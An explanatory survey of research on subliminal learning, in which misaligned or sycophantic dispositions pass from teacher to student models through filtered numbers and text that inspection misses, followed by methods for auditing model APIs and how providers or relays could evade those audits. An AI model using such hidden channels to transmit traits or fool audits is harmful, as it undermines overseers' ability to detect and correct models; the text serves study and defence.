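Transfer can occur when the student shares only some of the teacher's starting weights. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) gave the student the teacher's initial output weights but new random hidden layers. With enough auxiliary logits, the student learned to classify digits by training on noise. Transfer also occurred when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, and when it was a convolutional network.

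The output weights mattered much more. With new random weights for the class logits, accuracy stayed at chance regardless of the number of auxiliary logits. New weights for the auxiliary logits greatly weakened the effect. Brockers and colleagues explain that each auxiliary logit is a random projection of the teacher's hidden vector. A student that matches enough projections on enough inputs has to reproduce the hidden vector. It can then classify digits only if its class weights fit that vector.

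A single auxiliary logit produced students with 83% accuracy when there were enough noise images, but with only 1,000 noise images per pass through the data, accuracy levelled off at about 29% however many logits there were. Even with identical starting weights, transfer collapsed when very long hidden vectors caused the output weights to drift during training. Brockers and colleagues' results show that shared initialisation is not a strict prerequisite for transfer in general, although *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* calls it one.

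### Number sequences from a teacher that loves owls

A language model uses the same vocabulary for everything, so all its logits have a meaning. Cloud and colleagues instead restricted the teacher's output to numbers. They gave the teacher a system prompt telling it to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned (further trained) the original model on the rest, without the system prompt. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), this filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data.

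The resulting student named owls as its favourite animal much more often than the original model did. It also named them more often than a control student fine-tuned on numbers that the original model had written without the system prompt. The control rules out the explanation that training on any list of numbers makes a model name owls more often.

The size of the effect varies widely. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus et al., 2025) reports a 60% success rate for owls with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, but only seven successes among 18 animals in the original results for Qwen2.5-7B. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B students named the teacher's animal almost every time. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found no transfer with Llama 3.1.

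Harmful dispositions can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers and harmless reasoning. Students trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers to open questions, but students of aligned teachers did not. Misalignment also passed through number sequences, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

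Later work has found other routes:

- **Other kinds of text.** *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes transfer in eight new tasks, including lists of names, minerals and chemical elements. In a summarisation task, a preference for whales transferred at close to 100% and one for giraffes not at all.
- **Scores alone.** Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had a judge model with a hidden trait score a student's own replies. The student acquired the trait without seeing any text from the judge.
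- **Images.** Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used a student trained on number sequences as the text encoder of an image generator. The generator then produced the student's animal more often, but preferences for a colour or style did not carry over.

Transfer through number sequences is weak between unrelated models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the teacher's preference to another GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to a shared starting checkpoint. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found weak transfer between different base models.

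The student may also acquire a preference related to the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". Across 900 tests with colours, cities and animals, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of cases, and a trait from the same group gained more in 56.4%. An evaluation that tests only for the teacher's exact preference would miss much of this transfer.

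### Entangled tokens and divergence tokens

Zur and colleagues suggest that the numbers transmit the preference because the output layer has to represent tens of thousands of tokens in a few thousand dimensions. Some unrelated tokens, which they call *entangled*, have similar rows in the layer's weight matrix, so raising the probability of one also raises the other's. In Qwen2.5-7B, "owl" is entangled with "087". A teacher that favors "owl" should therefore write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" more often should become slightly more likely to say "owl".

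They tested the second half of this chain without any training. Telling the model in its system prompt that it loved the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%. Similar prompts worked for 12 of the 18 animals. Entangled numbers also appeared unusually often in most of the corresponding teachers' datasets.

A small difference in probability shows up clearly in a large dataset. In 30,000 draws, a token with a probability of 0.1% appears about 30 times and one with 0.2% about 60 times, while chance typically shifts these counts by only five to eight. Zur and colleagues compare this with how soft labels leaked memorised answers in Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments. Zur and colleagues also had the teacher sample only tokens with a probability above 5%, which reduced the success rate for owls from 60% to about 28%, so rare tokens contribute to the effect but can't account for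 all of it.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues tested the leakage explanation more strictly in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) and found that a preference can pass to a student without either leakage through random sampling or general token entanglement. If a teacher always picks its most probable token, a single reply gives no information about the second most probable one. But across thousands of prompts, the teacher's preference will sometimes change which of two almost equally probable numbers it picks. Schrodi and colleagues use the term *divergence tokens* for the places where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens.

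These tokens make up only around 5% of the total, as Brockers and colleagues recount, but excluding them from training removed most of the transfer. Fine-tuning a single early layer of the student was enough to pass on the preference, and paraphrasing the prompts usually prevented this. Nief and colleagues also found that always picking the most probable token worked best for transferring a preference for cats, although a preference for eagles transferred better at higher temperatures.

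Zhao and Zhong's cross-trait study also tests entanglement. They measured how strongly each teacher's preference showed in the ten numbers most entangled with a given answer. For ordinary fine-tuning on numbers, this measure hardly correlated with transfer (between −0.13 and 0.06 for four kinds of traits). Transfer correlated better with how similarly two preferences shifted the probabilities of all the numbers (between 0.28 and 0.63). The few most entangled numbers therefore explain little about which related preferences a student will acquire.

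### Many weak correlations

A more general theory extends the finding that a few thousand directions describe much of a language model's behaviour across whole texts. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues proposed it in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), and Shetty, Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes with the same title, set out the argument. They assume *log-linearity*, which means that the log-probability of a reply $r$ to a prompt $p$ under a system prompt $s$ is roughly the inner product of two vectors:

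$$\log \Pr(r\mid p,s) \approx \langle\phi(s),\,\psi(p,r)\rangle$$

The first vector depends only on the system prompt and the second only on the prompt and reply. Adding the system prompt "You really love owls" therefore changes the log-probability by about

$$\langle\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing),\,\psi(p,r)\rangle$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for no system prompt. For replies drawn from the owl-loving teacher, the average change is the KL divergence between the distributions with and without the prompt, so it can't be negative. The teacher's number sequences therefore lean, on average, in the same direction as an explicit declaration of love for owls.

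Each example may have only a slight effect in the owl direction, but these effects add up. If 10,000 examples each contribute 0.05, the total is 500. By comparison, 10,000 independent random contributions of typical size 1 would largely cancel, leaving a total of around 100. Fine-tuning moves the model in the combined direction, so the model begins to behave as if it had the system prompt.

If the theory is right, nobody needs to generate special data to pass on a disposition. *Logit-linear selection* starts with an ordinary collection of preference pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected reply to the same prompt, and keeps the pairs for which a system prompt most increases a model's preference for the preferred reply. If the preferred reply's log-probability exceeds the rejected reply's by 0.5 without the system prompt and by 0.8 with it, the pair scores 0.3. Models trained on the selected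 pairs acquired animal preferences, replied in another language although all the selected text was in English, or became misaligned.

This covers more than number sequences, but it also makes stronger assumptions. The vectors $\psi(p,r)$ must stay nearly fixed during fine-tuning and be similar in different models. If they are, data selected with one model should sometimes influence another. Number sequences mostly don't influence other models, which suggests that their signal lies largely in what the models don't share.

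### One direction inside the model

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, by Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, looks for the preference inside the network. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour. The researchers computed one for the teacher by averaging how the system prompt changed its internal vectors, and one for the student by averaging how fine-tuning changed its internal vectors.

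The two vectors were closely aligned. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers almost entirely prevented the student from acquiring the preference, even though the teacher still had its system prompt. Using the vector without the system prompt did transfer the preference. Adding the student's vector to the original model reproduced the preference, and undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the student's preference.

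This helps predict which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, the vector's direct effect on the original model's answers correlated at 0.75 with the student's eventual preference. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect and the students learned no preference for them. The account also suggests why transfer between models is weak. Adding a "cat" vector makes any model talk about cats, but which numbers become more likely depends on accidents of that model's training. Steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's number sequences.

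Hadley and Gultepe's results contradict the account when the teacher is prompted. In Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, students of steered teachers acquired the steering vector, but students of prompted teachers acquired the preference without a comparable vector. Training only a steering vector on the prompted teachers' numbers also failed to transmit the preference. The two studies used different models and measured the vectors differently, so a steering vector may be the main way preferences are transmitted in some models but not in others.

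### Is low-rank training responsible?

Most of these experiments used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

In LoRA, the rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the update can have, and $\alpha$ controls its size. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

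In November 2026, Feng and colleagues showed that the learning rate had distorted this result. Lower ranks need larger learning rates, and once they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

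Other forms of regularisation had a similar effect to a low rank. At rank 256 and with 10,000 examples, students barely acquired the preference until the researchers penalised large updates, which raised transfer to about the level of rank 8 or higher. More unique examples also helped, but repeating a small set did not. LoRA isn't necessary for transfer, since full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference, though it needed orders of magnitude more data than rank 2. The researchers also found that ordinary gradient descent works with enough data, whereas Blank and colleagues had concluded that transfer requires optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight.

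How rank affects transfer is less clear for logit-linear selection. Feng and colleagues found that low-rank training transmits more than full fine-tuning there too, but a LessWrong post on subliminal learning at every rank reports that transfer grew with rank in that setting.

Nief and colleagues' finding that the student's preference depends on context still holds. When they fine-tuned Qwen at rank 8 with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under that same prompt. The figure was 13% without a system prompt and 1% with Qwen's default one, compared with 9% for the original model. An evaluation that uses a different system prompt from training could therefore miss a strong preference.

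### Removing the name without removing the preference

Madl argues that the explanations are compatible because different experiments activate different routes. His own experiments show two of them. In the first, he raised a teacher's probability of naming a particular brand, then trained students on its full next-token distributions for prompts made of random tokens. He excluded the brand's token from the loss, so the students were never trained to produce it.

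The student's probability of naming the brand on new prompts still rose to an average of 0.40 over ten brands and five seeds, about 2,500 times its original value. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.75. With the smallest Pythia model tested (410 million parameters), the students also mentioned the brand in every set of freely generated replies, while the original model never did.

Token entanglement caused the transfer, but the entangled words were related. When the excluded token was "seven", the student learned to favour "eight", "nine" and "six", whose rows in the output layer resemble that of "seven", so the probability of "seven" rose too. Also excluding the 100 closest neighbours from the loss reduced the excluded token's probability from 0.49 to 0.03. Excluding equally common but unrelated tokens instead had no effect. Removing the overlap between the token's row and those of its neighbours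 also stopped the transfer, while a comparable random edit changed nothing.

The related words include some of the teacher's most probable answers, so this route doesn't depend on rare samples. Across six target tokens, training on only the teacher's top choice gave an average probability of 0.51, compared with 0.55 for training on full distributions. Unlike most number-sequence transfer, entanglement through related words can also cross between models, because different models learn similar relations between words. The preference passed to RedPajama-3B, a separately trained model with the same tokeniser. When Madl used number sequences to transmit a preference for a digit, the same edit stopped the transfer, but the average probability was only 0.017.

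The second route is through the hidden layers. Madl trained a teacher to agree with users' factual claims whether or not they were true, and excluded words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" from the student's loss. The student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's extra tendency to agree with false claims. Excluding related words barely reduced this, and a student's hidden layers retained the tendency when Madl combined them with the original output layer. The training prompts contained factual claims, so this is weaker evidence of transfer through unrelated material than the number sequences are.

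### Transmitting a disposition and reading it

These experiments show that outputs can transmit a disposition to a related student, but not that an observer can read the disposition from the outputs. When Cloud and colleagues asked language models to classify the data, the models couldn't reliably detect the traits. Giving a model many examples in its prompt didn't help, and manual inspection revealed nothing.

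Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the numbers have any meaning that an observer might discover. A cat-loving teacher might, for example, write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. If transfer depended on meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They ran only this one version of the test, but it suggests that the signal depends at least partly on accidental features of the weights, which an observer without the model can't know.

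An observer who has the original model can do better. Hadley and Gultepe calculated the average gradient of the model's loss on each dataset, which shows how training on that data would push the model's internal vectors. For steered teachers, the gradients correlated with the steering vector for the right animal, clearly in Gemma and less so in Llama. For prompted teachers, the method failed in both models. The average internal vectors revealed nothing for either kind of teacher. Hadley and Gultepe doubt that they would have identified the animals without the correct steering vectors to compare against.

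Zur and colleagues could often match a dataset to an animal by counting the entangled numbers in it. Their method also requires the model's logits and a list of candidate animals, and it failed for some animals, including elephants. Hu and colleagues' prompt search usually identified the animal without a list of candidates, but it needed the model's weights. An observer can sometimes infer a model's disposition from number sequences, but the methods that have worked so far also require access to the model.

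A teacher's dispositions are often easier to read in text than in numbers. In *phantom transfer*, a teacher model with a preference, say for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary questions, and an automatic judge removes answers that hint at the preference. Unrelated models trained on the remaining answers can still acquire it. Feng and colleagues report that later work found subtle traces of the preference in those answers, which people and language models can often identify. So when a preference transfers to an unrelated model, the data may contain readable traces of it.

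Training a student can reveal traits hidden in the data. Someone who can't find a preference in a list of numbers can fine-tune a copy of the teacher's base model on the list and ask the copy about its favourite animal. Amjith and colleagues developed a method called the *weight lens* that uses the trained student's weights, and it identified the trait of nearly every student. Few outsiders have the weights of a proprietary model, but they can still train a suitable student if the provider lets customers fine-tune the same base model.

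### Testing soft labels or synthetic data before release

The most direct test is to train a student on the planned release, as a recipient would, and compare its behaviour with that of a control student trained on equivalent outputs from a model without the suspected disposition. Both students should start from the teacher's base model, because transfer is strongest there. A second pair trained from an unrelated base model shows whether the disposition also transfers to models that don't share the teacher's weights.

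The result can depend on how the student is trained. A fully fine-tuned student with 10,000 examples may show no preference where a low-rank student would show a strong one, so the assessor should include low ranks, tune the learning rate for each and train on the whole release. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed for generating the data mattered much more than the seed for training. Repeating the test on newly generated data is therefore more informative than training again on the same data.

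An evaluation of a student model should cover related traits and several system prompts, including the one used in training. Feng and colleagues also recommend testing with everyday requests, such as asking for a short story. Many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in ordinary replies.

Less demanding checks can help an assessor decide which dispositions to test first. An assessor who knows the teacher's system prompt can derive the prompt's steering vector and see which answers the vector promotes in the original model. In the cross-trait study, this measure's correlation with transfer through number sequences ranged from 0.35 to 0.80, depending on the kind of trait. It was the best or nearly the best of six measures.

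Madl's *coverage* measure uses the one-step argument. It compares the direction of the student's first update with the direction in which the teacher's weights changed, so it requires no student training. Across 54 kinds of noise in the digit experiment, its rank correlation with the student's accuracy was 0.95. For noise made of fine detail, coverage predicted an accuracy of 81.5% and the student reached 82.5%, although Madl had expected such noise to transmit little.

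The same measure, coverage, would have been misleading for token preferences in language models. A student that started from a separately trained version of Pythia had a quarter of the coverage of a student that shared the teacher's starting weights, but it acquired the preference at least as strongly in all eight comparisons. Low coverage is therefore not a reason to consider a dataset safe.

After training the student, the assessor can compare its token probabilities with the base model's on neutral prompts to find words that have become unusually likely. This can detect a preference for a brand, but not a habit that appears only under certain conditions. None of the four audits Madl tried detected the student that agreed with false claims. To find such a habit, the assessor has to guess the condition and include it in the questions, for instance by stating something false and seeing whether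 the student agrees.

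## Using probabilities to check which model is being served

Customers of a model API normally have to trust the provider about which model answers their requests. Providers sometimes change models without notice, by mistake or to save money. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 where an altered system prompt reached users of Grok on the social network X. A model's scores depend on its weights and its whole input, including the system prompt, so customers and investigators can use the same leaks to check what a provider is running.

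### Detecting a silent change

Chauvin and colleagues send an API the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the logprobs that come with it. Later they repeat the request and compare the numbers. The logprobs vary a little even when nothing has changed, because batching affects the arithmetic and successive requests may run on different hardware. The test therefore compares averages over several replies:

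$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average logprobs of token $i$ in the earlier and later replies, and $n$ is the number of different tokens that appeared. If a token is missing from one reply's list, it gets the lowest logprob in that list.

Suppose the averages for three tokens move from −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 to −0.53, −1.11 and −2.94. The differences are 0.03, 0.09 and 0.06, so $S$ is 0.06. To check whether noise could explain this, the test pools all the replies and splits them at random into two groups many times. If only 8 of 1,000 random splits give an $S$ of 0.06 or more, the p-value is 0.008.

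To measure sensitivity, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark of 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some versions had extra training on 1 to 512 examples, while others had noise added to their weights or some weights removed. The table compares logprob tracking with two text-based tests, using ten replies per prompt from each version.

| What the test compares | AUC | Cost of a year's hourly monitoring |
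|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Text of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Logprob tracking was about 1,000 times cheaper than comparing replies. Its AUC lead over the algebra test was within the margin of error, but it could detect much smaller changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra test needed one in 16 to be removed and the comparison of replies needed half. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with all three tests, probably because it changes the weights so little. In one model, a LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

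The prices are for sending each prompt once an hour, so collecting ten replies after a change takes ten hours. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At a 5% significance level, hourly tests would raise about 438 a year for a model that never changed. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints (each is one model offered by one provider). To limit false alarms, they reported a change only if $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

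In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with public weights. No provider confirmed any of them, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In one case the tokens changed but the probabilities didn't, which suggests a change to the tokeniser. An alarm is a reason to investigate, but it can't be used to tell a new model from new hardware.

This test needs only a short list of logprobs and no logit bias. In the researchers' survey of OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers' models, 23% of the endpoints that responded returned logprobs. A dishonest provider could recognise the repeated "x" and answer it from a stored copy. A provider can also make the test more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

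### Detecting a change from text alone

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, came close to this sensitivity without logprobs by looking for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If the leader's logit is $g$ higher than the runner-up's and no other token matters, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

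At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens tied for the highest logit each have a probability of 50%. An update to the model that opens a gap of 0.02 between their logits raises one of them to 88%. If the gap had started at 1, the same update would have had no visible effect.

Rounding and server fluctuations make exact ties common enough in practice, though they should almost never occur in theory. The researchers sent one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those whose answers varied. They found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

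A test that uses three new replies to each of five such prompts reached an AUC of 0.9 on an extended version of TinyChange. Running it hourly costs $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only test reached 0.61 at the same price. The new test detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

The test can't raise an alarm every time one of the tied tokens fails to appear, because three replies from an unchanged model all show the same token 25% of the time. The researchers therefore averaged over five prompts and, in live monitoring, required a shift to last at least four days. They found 8 changes among 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog corroborates one of them, in which the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. A provider can recognise repeated one-token prompts as easily as the letter "x".

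### Tracing an output to its model

Change detection compares an endpoint's outputs with its earlier ones. Tracing an output to a particular model requires a property that other models don't share, and the output layer provides one. As the extraction attacks showed, a model with $d$ hidden dimensions can vary its logits in only $d$ directions, and its output layer determines those directions.

In the toy model with four tokens, the logit of D is always twice that of A minus that of B. The same relation holds for logprobs, because the constant that softmax removes cancels out:

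$$\log p_D = 2\log p_A - \log p_B$$

Outputs from a model with a different output layer would almost certainly violate these relations. In a 2024 study, Finlayson and colleagues found that an output from one training checkpoint of a small Pythia model fitted that checkpoint's relations but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it, or those of similar models.

Once an investigator has mapped a candidate model's relations, checking one output takes slightly more than $d$ logprobs. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, collecting them takes just over 1,000 queries if the API allows logit bias and returns five logprobs per reply. The investigator doesn't need to know the prompt. If the logprobs change but the relations don't, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the relations change too, the provider has retrained the output layer.

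A match is strong evidence that a provider is serving a particular model, but a mismatch doesn't rule out copying, because slight fine-tuning can change a copied model's relations. Anyone who has collected enough outputs from a model can also fake a match by inventing new outputs that obey the same relations.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, found a second constraint that is much harder to fake. It is the ellipsoid that results from rescaling the hidden vector to a fixed length, as in Khilar's toy model, and each model has its own. If the toy model rescaled its hidden vectors to length 1, every output would also have to satisfy

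$$(\log p_C - \log p_B)^2 + (\log p_C - \log p_A)^2 = 1$$

The hidden vector (0.6, 0.8) gives logits of 0.6, 0.8, 1.4 and 0.4, which pass both tests. The logits 1, 2, 3 and 0 satisfy the linear relation but fail the other test, because the left side of its equation comes to 5.

A verifier checks a real output by undoing the last layer's calculation and measuring the length of the resulting vector. The verifier needs the parameters of the output layer and the rescaling step, but not the prompt or any other weights. Finlayson and colleagues tested the method on outputs from four open models, after adjusting each output to obey the other models' linear relations. The true source was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The method even distinguished the final version of OLMo 2 from the checkpoint before it.

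A forger without the weights would first have to work out the ellipsoid from the model's outputs. The number of API queries needed grows slightly faster than $d^3$, and the calculation time grows as $d^6$. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo. For a model with 8,192 dimensions at GPT-4-turbo prices, they would cost about $16 million. For a typical model with 70 billion parameters, the calculation would take thousands of years on 64 processors, although this estimate extrapolates from ellipsoids with at most 256 dimensions.

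This protection is weaker than cryptography. Doubling $d$ makes the calculation 64 times as long, whereas adding one bit to a cryptographic key doubles the work of guessing it. Nobody has proved that a forger must find the whole ellipsoid, so a faster method may exist. Anyone who can verify the signature also knows enough to forge it. The signature covers each token's distribution separately, so a forger could splice together genuine distributions from different replies and pass off the result as a text the model wrote.

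The signature is easy to remove, since almost any change to the logprobs or the last layer destroys it. A constant temperature is an exception, because it scales all outputs off the ellipsoid by the same factor, which leaves the signature detectable. If the API returns fewer than $d$ logprobs, a verifier can sometimes rule a model out but can't confirm a match. The signature can therefore help a provider prove that an output is genuine, but a verifier can't rely on it to identify a model when the provider chooses to hide which one it is serving.

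### Recognising a modified copy

Fine-tuning a model changes its output layer, so an investigator trying to identify the original model needs evidence that survives further training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* provides the strongest test of this kind for an investigator who has the original training data in order. Language models memorize passages seen late in training better than earlier ones, and this pattern remains after fine-tuning. The test measures the rank correlation between passages' positions in the original training run and their log-probabilities under the suspect model.

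If the developer shuffled the data, an independent model won't systematically assign higher probabilities to the later passages, so the false-alarm rate is known exactly, whatever the data contain. The p-value was about one in a hundred million or lower for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models.

The test needs the probabilities of specified tokens, which a top-k list often omits. Investigators can estimate these probabilities from sampled answers, or use text that the suspect has already published. One method of using published text is to look for overlaps with the training data, which takes several hundred thousand tokens. Another method needs only a few hundred tokens, but the developer has to repeat the last part of the training run, for example the final 1%, several times with the data in a different order. A provider could probably weaken all of these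 tests with extensive further training, because new data overwrites what the model memorized earlier.

When the order of the training data is unknown, a checker can look for shared mistakes instead. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, select multiple-choice questions to which the original model confidently gives a wrong answer that unrelated models rarely give. On 40 such questions, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B repeated 39 of the original's answers, while an unrelated model matched 10, as expected from guessing among four options. Across 770 pairs of models, the method recognised 87.8% of related pairs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Choosing the questions requires the original model's logits, but the suspect model only has to return text. Zhang and colleagues assume that the provider doesn't try to detect the questions or change its answers to them.

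### Catching a cheaper substitute

Customers who buy access through a *relay*, a reseller of other companies' models, may receive a cheaper model than they paid for. They can check by asking the model to make random choices, because models' "random" choices follow strong patterns. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the answers with a stored sample from the official API. An audit costs less than five cents. A smaller check in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses about 120 one-token replies, but its error rate is 10.6%.

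These habits depend on the conversation. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that Gemma-3-27B gave 3 as its random digit 94% of the time in a new conversation, but 7 in most long ones. Tests that used reference answers from new conversations therefore wrongly flagged honest providers. Tian also trained a simple classifier that recognised 98% of common audit questions while flagging only 1% of ordinary requests. A relay could use such a classifier to send audit questions to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute.

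Tests that use ordinary requests avoid this problem. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run their own copy of the advertised model and calculate how surprising it finds each reply:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the negative log-probability of the token at position $t$, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are its expected value and variance under the model. Honest providers use different temperatures and penalties, which shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore chooses the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. Most of the experiments set a threshold of 5 to 8 such replies out of 200 and treated a higher count as evidence of substitution.

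Non-target probabilities also matter here, but they come from the auditor's own copy of the model. When Mei and colleagues used only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, the detection rate in one setting fell from 69% to 8%. Their method almost never detected one deployment of the advertised model's previous release when the replies were long, and it usually flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt.

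A relay can also use the genuine model at the start of a conversation and then switch to a substitute. The substitute tends to imitate the style of the earlier replies, which makes it harder to recognise. Tian sends the same conversation to the official model four times and ranks the relay's reply among the four official replies by how much each resembles the advertised model's writing. Testing one turn can detect at most 25% of substitutes at a 5% significance level, so the test combines several turns.

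| Text-only test | Queries to the suspect | What else the auditor needs | False alarms | Substitutes detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices (Miao and colleagues) | 250 | 5,000 stored answers from the official API | 5% by design | Nearly all, if every reply comes from the substitute |
| Surprising replies (Mei and colleagues) | 200 | The advertised model's weights | At most 6.9% for any of 26 honest endpoints | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with one reply in ten substituted |
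| Ranking within a conversation (Tian) | 4 turns | 16 calls to the official API | 5.6% | 81% |

A relay that knows how the ranking works can generate several replies and return the one that looks most genuine. In Tian's tests on open models, returning the best of eight replies reduced the detection rate from 90% to 78%. *AgentProv* (2026) compares models that operate other software by the tools they choose instead of what they write, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of models tested.

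### What a signature gives away

Mapping a model's linear relations also reveals its hidden dimension and most of its output layer. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues argued that the gain in accountability justified this, since a competitor learns little of use from these details and cheaper access to full distributions only makes known attacks more efficient. PILS, a prompt inversion method, later relied on that efficiency.

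The provider has to disclose the last layer's parameters to whoever verifies the ellipsoid signature, so the method suits a regulator or another trusted third party better than the general public. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a lawsuit over a harmful reply that the provider denies having generated, in which the third party checks the logprobs.

Monitoring for changes discloses far less. If callers can't set logit bias, a short list of logprobs for one token may reveal the model's number format, but it is little help in recovering prompts or the output layer. If a provider withholds logprobs altogether, customers can still use the text-only tests, which can detect most changes and substitutions. But those tests can't trace a single one-token reply to its source, whereas the signatures can when the full distribution is available.

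## What rounding, truncation and noise protect

A provider that wants to limit these leaks without withholding every score can make the scores coarser, leave some out or falsify them. It can also train the model so that its scores reveal less. Most of these measures also make the service less useful to customers who use the scores honestly.

### Rounding

Rounding hides differences between the scores that matter most in a membership test. At two decimals, probabilities of 0.9990 and 0.9999 both become 1.00, although their log-odds are 6.9 and 9.2. In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, the photograph's scores averaged 6 for models that had trained on it and 3 for the rest. An attacker who allowed one false accusation in a thousand needed a score of 6.09.

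With two decimals, every score above 5.29 appears as a confidence of 1.00. An attacker who treats every 1.00 as a sign of membership correctly flags 76% of the models that trained on the photograph, but also wrongly flags 1.1% of those that didn't. To bring the false positive rate back down to 0.1%, the attacker would have to ignore ten out of eleven 1.00s at random, and would then detect about 7% of the models that trained on it instead of 46%.

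Honest users also lose the distinction between 0.9990 and 0.9999. If the model's confidence is reliable, the first means one error in 1,000 and the second means one in 10,000, a difference that matters to a bank that approves payments automatically.

An attacker can avoid the problem by measuring the gap between logits with logit bias, or by using an attack that needs only labels. Rounding the model's weights doesn't help either. Carlini and colleagues stored the weights of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with 8 and then 4 bits each, and still recovered the same hidden dimension with the same number of queries.

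### Returning fewer scores

Rounding and top-k truncation both leave the top answer intact, so a competitor can ignore the probabilities and copy the model from its answers. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) measured how much less accurate this makes the copy. They sent 50,000 photographs from an unrelated collection to each image classifier and trained a copy on the replies. Using only the top answers instead of the probabilities lowered the copy's accuracy by 0.2 points for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The largest loss was 23.4 points, for a model that distinguishes 200 species of birds. Withholding probabilities therefore protects a model with many classes much better than one with few.

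Truncation does more to protect hidden inputs. Lists of ten probabilities were useless to Morris and colleagues' prompt inverter, and 20 logits revealed little about background objects in images. A caller who can set logit bias can undo this protection. Lists this short also prevent auditors without that access from confirming an ellipsoid signature.

In experiments by Choquette-Choo and colleagues on small image classifiers, returning only labels made membership inference only slightly more expensive. Their boundary attack matched the attack that uses confidences with about 2,500 queries per record, which would cost 25 cents at one commercial service's prices. Even with fewer than 100 queries, label-only attacks did four percentage points better than checking whether the model classifies the record correctly.

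### Restricting logit bias

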